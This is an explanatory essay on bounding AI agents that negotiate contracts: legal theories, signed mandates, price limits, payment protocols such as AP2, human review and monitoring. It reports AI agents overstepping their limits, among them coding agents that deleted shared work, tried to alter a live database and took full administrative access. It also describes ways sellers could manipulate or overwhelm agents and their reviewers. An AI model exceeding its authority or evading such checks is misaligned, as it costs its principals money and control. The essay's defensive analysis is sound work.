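Companies can set their own terms for automated contracting without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of clauses that businesses could put into their own agreements. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association of lawyers, has not approved the draft, and the clauses would bind only companies that agreed to them.

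In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue for a larger change, in which the law would treat contracting software as a legal agent. Courts could then apply the existing rules on actual and apparent authority instead of searching for a programmer's intentions. In the link dispute, the result would often be the same, since the operator could still rely on an ordinary $8,500 acceptance. The change would help more with the $85,000 acceptance, because no operator could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to pay ten times the asking price.

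A more radical proposal is to give some AI systems legal personality, so that they could own assets and owe debts as companies do. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised this possibility in a 2025 discussion paper without recommending it. A human agent who signs without authority may have to compensate the other side personally, but software could do so only if somebody had first given it money or insurance. Otherwise, a company could let an agent with no assets sign its risky contracts, and the operator that had reserved the fibre would be unable to recover its losses.

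## Which limits and approvals should bound a negotiating agent?

Courts will usually hold a company to an ordinary price that its agent accepted, so the company needs to catch a bad deal before the agent accepts it. It can check each proposed deal against fixed limits and pass doubtful ones to a person. But every limit misses some bad deals, and people grow careless when they have too many to approve.

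Suppose the company now rents 10-gigabit links regularly, and so many others do too that a publisher reports a reference price of $7,000 a month. The company gives its agent this mandate:

- rent one link per deal, between two named sites, for one month, with no automatic renewal
- buy only from four approved carriers
- pay at most $9,000 per deal
- commit at most $25,000 a month in total
- pass a deal to a person if its price is more than 10% from the reference price, which means below $6,300 or above $7,700

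The price band replaces the $8,000 ceiling of the earlier examples as the point where a person takes over.

### From mandate to acceptance

A manager authorized to buy links signs the mandate digitally, and the checking software verifies the signature before the agent begins. This catches forged or altered mandates, and an expiry date catches old ones. But a signed mandate is still valid if the manager wrote it carelessly, for example by forgetting to rule out automatic renewal.

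The list of approved carriers keeps the agent from dealing with sellers the company hasn't vetted, as long as the software also confirms who is sending the messages. An approved carrier can still be dishonest. The agent also must not be able to edit the list, or a seller could persuade the agent to add it.

The price cap and the price band prevent different mistakes. The cap is a fixed number that nobody outside the company can change, but it would let the agent pay $8,900 for a link that others rent for $7,000. The band prevents that, and its lower edge blocks offers that look too low. A quote of $720 probably has a misplaced decimal point, and an unusually cheap chemical may be the wrong grade. Neither limit makes the agent compare sellers. If one carrier asks $7,600 and another $6,900, both prices are within the limits, so a company might also require three quotes before the agent accepts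 any offer.

A quantity limit stops an agent from ordering ten links instead of one, but it doesn't stop the agent from placing ten separate orders for one link each. The monthly budget is meant to prevent that.

The budget works only if the software counts commitments as well as payments. Suppose the company has paid for two links at $7,500 each and agreed to rent a third at the same price, but hasn't yet been invoiced for it. If the software counts only the $15,000 already paid, a fourth link at that price would seem to fit the budget, but it would bring total commitments to $30,000. The payments company Dakota therefore counts scheduled payments against an agent's budget. Dakota also requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee to an existing mandate, because each new payee otherwise brings a new budget.

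Open offers should also count toward the agent's spending limit. If the agent sends binding offers of $7,500 to four carriers and all of them accept, it has committed $30,000. The software can reserve money for each open offer, but then the agent can bargain with only three carriers at once. Alternatively, the agent can make non-binding offers until it has chosen a carrier.

The check on terms should cover the whole commitment, including any renewal. Software can easily reject an offer with a field marked "renews automatically", but it may miss the same term in the text of a long attachment. The most reliable remedy is for the two companies to sign a framework contract beforehand. The agents then fill in a few fields, such as price, dates and availability, and nothing else they write has any legal effect. This prevents the agents from inventing new kinds of deals, although that ability was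 one reason to use language models.

### Six offers

The table shows what happens to six offers. Except in the fourth row, the agent has not yet bought anything that month.

| Offer | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 from an approved carrier | None objects | Agent accepts alone |
| $8,900 from an approved carrier | Price band | A person decides |
| $7,500 from an unknown seller | Seller list | Blocked |
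| $7,500 for the fourth link this month | Budget, since the total would be $30,000 | Blocked |
| $7,500 with automatic renewal | Permitted terms | Blocked, if the software finds the clause |
| $8,900 when somebody has inflated the reference price to $8,100 | None objects | Agent accepts alone |

Only the $8,900 offer goes through ordinary review. The company might accept it if the link is urgent and no other carrier has capacity, which a reviewer can check in a few minutes. Vetting an unknown seller takes longer because somebody has to check whether it controls the fibre and can pay a refund if the link fails. The budget owner must approve the extra $7,500 purchase. If the employee who reviews prices could also raise the budget, one hurried approval would bypass both the price review and the budget limit.

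The inflated reference price defeats the band completely. Suppose the publisher averages five deals, four of them at $7,000, and two friendly companies report the fifth at $12,500. The reference price becomes

(4 × 7,000 + 12,500) / 5 = $8,100

and the upper edge of the band rises to $8,910. The agent then accepts $8,900, which is $1,200 more than the band would have allowed before. The two friendly companies may have lost nothing, because one can return the money to the other in a different deal.

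The $9,000 cap still limits the loss on each deal, and the budget would stop the third such purchase. To catch the first, the company needs information that does not depend on the publisher's average, such as a competing quote, a second publisher or the price it paid last month. It could also send every deal to a reviewer after the reference price moves by more than 5% in a week. Some of these would be false alarms, because prices also jump when a ship's anchor cuts a cable. The reviewer can check for news of a damaged cable, which a program that only compares two numbers cannot do.

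### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

A company could write the whole mandate into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The best models in the tests described earlier kept to price limits set this way, but even a breach rate of 0.1% would mean an average of one breach a day at a company making 1,000 deals a day.

Leading models still exceed their authority in ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents inside the company that deleted shared work after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another agent that had to arrange read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check blocked it.

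No study seems to have tested the same negotiating agents with the same limits, first in a prompt and then in code. A simple price cap hardly needs such a test, because a program that checks a $9,500 price against a $9,000 cap will reject it every time, however persuasive the seller is. But the agent may be able to bypass the program. If it can email "Agreed at $9,500", the buyer may already be committed by the time the program checks the payment. Only the checking program should be able to send a binding acceptance, and the framework contract should state that no other message counts as one.

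A hard check can also contain a programming mistake. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a draft standard for agents' payments, defines a price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read a cap of 900,000 cents ($9,000) as $900,000 would approve an $85,000 link. Somebody has to test each limit with offers just above and just below it, in every currency the agent uses.

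The prompt is still needed to guide the bargaining, because a hard check can only reject bad deals. The prompt can tell the agent to aim for $6,800 and collect three quotes. It should probably leave out the $9,000 cap, because an agent cannot reveal a number it has never received. This protection is incomplete, because an agent whose $7,800 acceptance is sent to a person for approval can guess where the band ends.

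A fixed program cannot reliably find every renewal clause in a contract, so a company might use a second language model to look for them. Anthropic built a similar reviewer for its coding agent. The reviewer sees the user's instructions and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. It still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

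Anthropic's reviewer ignores text from outside sources, where an attacker might plant instructions, but a contract reviewer has to read what the seller wrote. The contract reviewer should therefore be able to block or escalate a deal, but never to overrule a hard check.

### Signed mandates for payments

Technology and payment companies are building some of these controls into standards for shopping agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that AP2 moved in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys. The alliance is still reviewing and developing it, so the details may change.

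AP2 uses a checkout mandate, which goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which goes to the firms that handle the money and covers how much the agent may pay. A user who is present inspects the finished order and signs both. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who will be absent signs "open" mandates beforehand, after the agent has repeated back its understanding of what to buy.

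If the company used AP2 to rent the link without anyone present, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The manager signs open mandates that contain the limits and a public key belonging to the agent.
2. The carrier prepares the order and signs its terms.
3. The agent's software signs "closed" mandates for that exact order.
4. The payment provider checks the payment mandate against the manager's limits and releases a payment credential.
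5. The carrier checks the checkout mandate and completes the order.
6. The carrier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to perform all these checks, even when a participant otherwise uses a language model. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that code also inspect each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. This gives the company the check enforced by code that it needs before acceptance.

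Each closed mandate includes a hash, a short code calculated from the order that changes if any character of the order changes. If the carrier's system later shows 99.9% availability and the buyer's shows 99.99%, the two sides can use the hash to check which version the agent signed. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) adds these signatures to a broader standard for online shopping. Matching records prove which terms the two sides accepted, but those terms can still include an unwanted renewal clause.

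AP2's built-in limits cover much of the link mandate, though not all of it.

| Rule for the link | Built into AP2 v0.2? |
|---|---|
| Four approved carriers | Yes |
| One link between two named sites | Yes, if the carrier gives that link its own item code |
| $9,000 cap per deal | Yes |
| $25,000 monthly budget | Yes, with a new mandate each month |
| Within 10% of the reference price | No, only a fixed price range |
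| No automatic renewal | No |

Developers can add limits by publishing a format and a rule for checking them. A limit on renewal would be useful, but every firm that has to enforce it would first need to support it.

AP2 protects the buyer's cap better than the intent wallet, which shows the operator how much the agent may spend. The $9,000 figure is in the payment mandate, so the carrier doesn't need to see it unless the carrier processes its own payments. The agent reveals only the parts of a mandate that a check requires, and a carrier can confirm that it is on the approved list without learning which rivals are also on it.

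However, AP2 is designed for shopping. Its first version supports payments such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later, whereas a company that rents a network link often pays an invoice weeks afterwards. AP2 also leaves negotiation to other software. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, points out that the signatures do not protect the catalogue data and messages that shaped the order. If a carrier's agent falsely claims that the cheaper route is full, the buyer's agent may order a more expensive one, and AP2 will still securely record the purchase.

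Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of helping sellers distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its request, and the seller uses the agent's public key to confirm that nobody has altered it. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that sellers check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The request states whether the agent is there to browse or buy, and can identify the customer and include payment details.

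An attacker might copy a genuine request and send it again. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each signature therefore contains a value the agent uses only once, and the signature in its example expires after an hour. These measures would stop an impostor from renting a link in the company's name, but the company's own agent could still rent one at a foolish price. A buyer would therefore need Visa's kind of check as well as a mandate.

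### How many deals can a person review?

Suppose the company's agents make 1,000 deals a day, 5% go to a person, and each review takes six minutes. The reviews take

1,000 × 0.05 × 6 = 300 minutes

or five hours, which is most of one employee's day.

The width of the price band largely determines this workload. The table assumes that honest prices follow a bell curve around the reference price, with a standard deviation of 5%. The last column shows a day when the market rises by 5% before the publisher updates the reference price.

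| Band | Ordinary day | Day when prices jump 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% either way | 317 reviews, 32 hours | 523 reviews, 52 hours |
| 10% either way | 46 reviews, 4.6 hours | 160 reviews, 16 hours |
| 15% either way | 3 reviews, 16 minutes | 23 reviews, 2.3 hours |

With the 10% band, one reviewer can handle an ordinary day, but the workload more than triples on the day when careful review matters most. A company that staffs for the average day will then either lose deals to delays or approve them without proper review. It should decide in advance that unanswered requests expire, because automatic approval would let deals through unreviewed whenever the reviewer fell behind.

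Even a reviewer with enough time may not notice a bad request. The best figures come from coding agents, which ask users to approve commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

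Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences, so they may have been less careful than an employee spending the company's money. But the early figure of 17% suggests that tiredness was not the only problem and that many people were clicking through from the start.

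Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Users may be paying attention when they approve requests, since most individual commands are harmless, but a plan gives them something substantial to judge. For the link, a company could ask an employee to approve the month's buying plan, with its sellers, quantities and price range, instead of every purchase.

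Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 clinicians in New York responded to more than a million computer reminders. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time.

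That study was observational, and clinicians who received many reminders may have had patients for whom more of the advice was unsuitable. Still, it suggests that a company should remove repetitive requests before it hires more reviewers. If one approved carrier always charges 12% above the reference price because its route is faster, asking about it every week teaches the reviewer to click "approve". The company should decide once whether the route is worth the extra money and change the rule for that carrier. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant. After the hospital cut alerts by 75%, its staff accepted them more readily.

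Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about agents that handle files, links 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to uninformative requests. These requests showed the command an agent wanted to run but not how it would affect the user's files. For the link, an equally uninformative request would show only "Approve $7,500?" A better one would show the reference price, the other quotes, the total cost if the contract renews, and any wording that differs from the standard contract. Ordinary code should take these facts from the offer, since a summary by the negotiating agent may repeat the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch.

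Escalating more actions to reviewers can make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who grow less reliable as requests accumulate. A larger number of dangerous actions got through when every action went to review than when only some did. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it in people. A seller could exploit the same weakness by sending dozens of odd but harmless requests before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks of this kind.

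A rough calculation helps in deciding which deals deserve a review:

value of a review = chance the deal is bad × loss if it is × chance the reviewer catches it

Suppose one in twenty escalated deals would cost the company $1,200 too much. A reviewer who catches 80% of them saves an average of $48 per review. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about $8, barely more than the $6 cost of a six-minute review at $60 an hour. A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by occasionally giving them a fake bad deal, as Anthropic did, and cancelling it if a reviewer approves it.

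Under the same formula, it is better to send expensive or uncertain deals to a person and leave the rest to hard checks. Microsoft makes a similar argument about agents in general, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Amazon's system for building agents lets a person either confirm an action or take over and change its details. For the $8,900 link, the reviewer could send a counter-offer of $7,900, which a yes-or-no request would not allow.

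### Records, monitoring and stopping

After a deal, the company needs a record of the offers, the mandate in force, the reference price at the time, the result of each check, and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also keep the seller's messages and the version of the language model, because AP2's receipts show what the agent signed but not what led it to sign. The log prevents nothing by itself, but if somebody reads it, it helps the company settle a dispute and correct the rule that failed. Sellers must not see the log, because it also contains the company's limits.

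Monitoring can reveal problems that don't show up in any single deal. If half the month's prices fall between $7,600 and $7,700, the carriers have probably discovered the edge of the price band. If one carrier suddenly wins every purchase, the agent may be accepting whichever reply arrives first. Neither pattern breaks the mandate, so the hard checks would not flag it.

People who monitor an agent face the same limits as people who approve its actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* warns that agents can outpace their overseers long before anything visibly fails, and that people who trust the output may lose the skill to judge it. Some signals should therefore stop the agent automatically. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Three blocked acceptances in a row would be a good reason to pause a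 negotiating agent, because it has probably misunderstood its mandate or a seller is manipulating it.

A kill switch should withdraw the agent's open offers and revoke its mandate with every carrier and payment firm. Short mandates provide a backup because the agent's authority soon expires even if the switch fails or people react too slowly, as they did at Knight Capital. AP2 recommends the shortest duration that lets the agent finish its task.

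### The case against tight limits

Every limit that stops a bad deal will also stop some good ones. Suppose the company needs 100 links over a year, and for ten of them the best available price is $8,200. Each of those is still worth $800 to the company, which would pay up to $9,000. If half the offers expire before a reviewer responds, the company loses

5 × $800 = $4,000

Widening the band to 20% would let the agent accept all ten links without waiting for a reviewer. But if carriers learn of the wider band and raise the price of the other 90 links by an average of $50, the company pays $4,500 more. The better choice depends on how quickly reviewers answer and how much the carriers can learn, and each company has to measure both.

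Tight limits can also make an agent predictable. A carrier that sees $7,690 accepted in a second and $7,710 delayed for an hour will soon ask for $7,690 every time. The company could change the edge of the band at random each day, say between 8% and 12%, for the same reason Rani proposed adding randomness to an agent's offers. It could also have the agent collect more quotes, which gives each carrier a reason to ask for less than the maximum.

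The cost of human review is a weaker objection for large deals. Reviewing all 1,000 deals at six minutes each would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 employees. At $60 an hour, each review would cost $6, which is less than 0.1% of the price of a $7,500 link but 12% of the price of a $50 box of cables. For expensive purchases, the main difficulties are delay and attention, since thirteen inattentive reviewers may catch few more mistakes than one would.

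The usual answer is to start with tight limits and relax them as the agent builds a track record. At first the agent might only suggest offers, which the company compares with what its employees do. It could then negotiate by itself but need approval for each deal. If that went well, it could close deals within a 5% band and a budget for one link a month, and later within the full mandate.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They seem to replace routine approval with closer attention to exceptions. But growing trust is a poor measure of reliability if nobody checks the finished work. Before widening a negotiating agent's mandate, a company should set the error rate it will accept,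 then audit a random sample of deals, including those the agent closed alone.

A short record without breaches is weak evidence that an agent will keep to its mandate. An agent that breaks its mandate in 1% of deals still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 deals without a breach. A company that makes 1,000 deals a day can complete 300 in less than a day, while one that rents one link a month would need 25 years. The second company can run simulated negotiations instead, but real carriers may try tricks that the simulation leaves out.

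The agent's record also has to come from deals similar to those it would newly be allowed to make. Three hundred good purchases of $50 cables show little about how it would handle a $300,000 chemical contract, where a seller has much more to gain from deceiving it. Some sellers may behave well until the limits rise. The company should raise one limit at a time so it can tell which change caused any new failures.

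If the developer replaces the language model, the agent's track record comes from different software, so the company should return the agent to the narrower band and repeat its tests before restoring the full mandate. It should do the same after a serious breach or when the reference price becomes unreliable.
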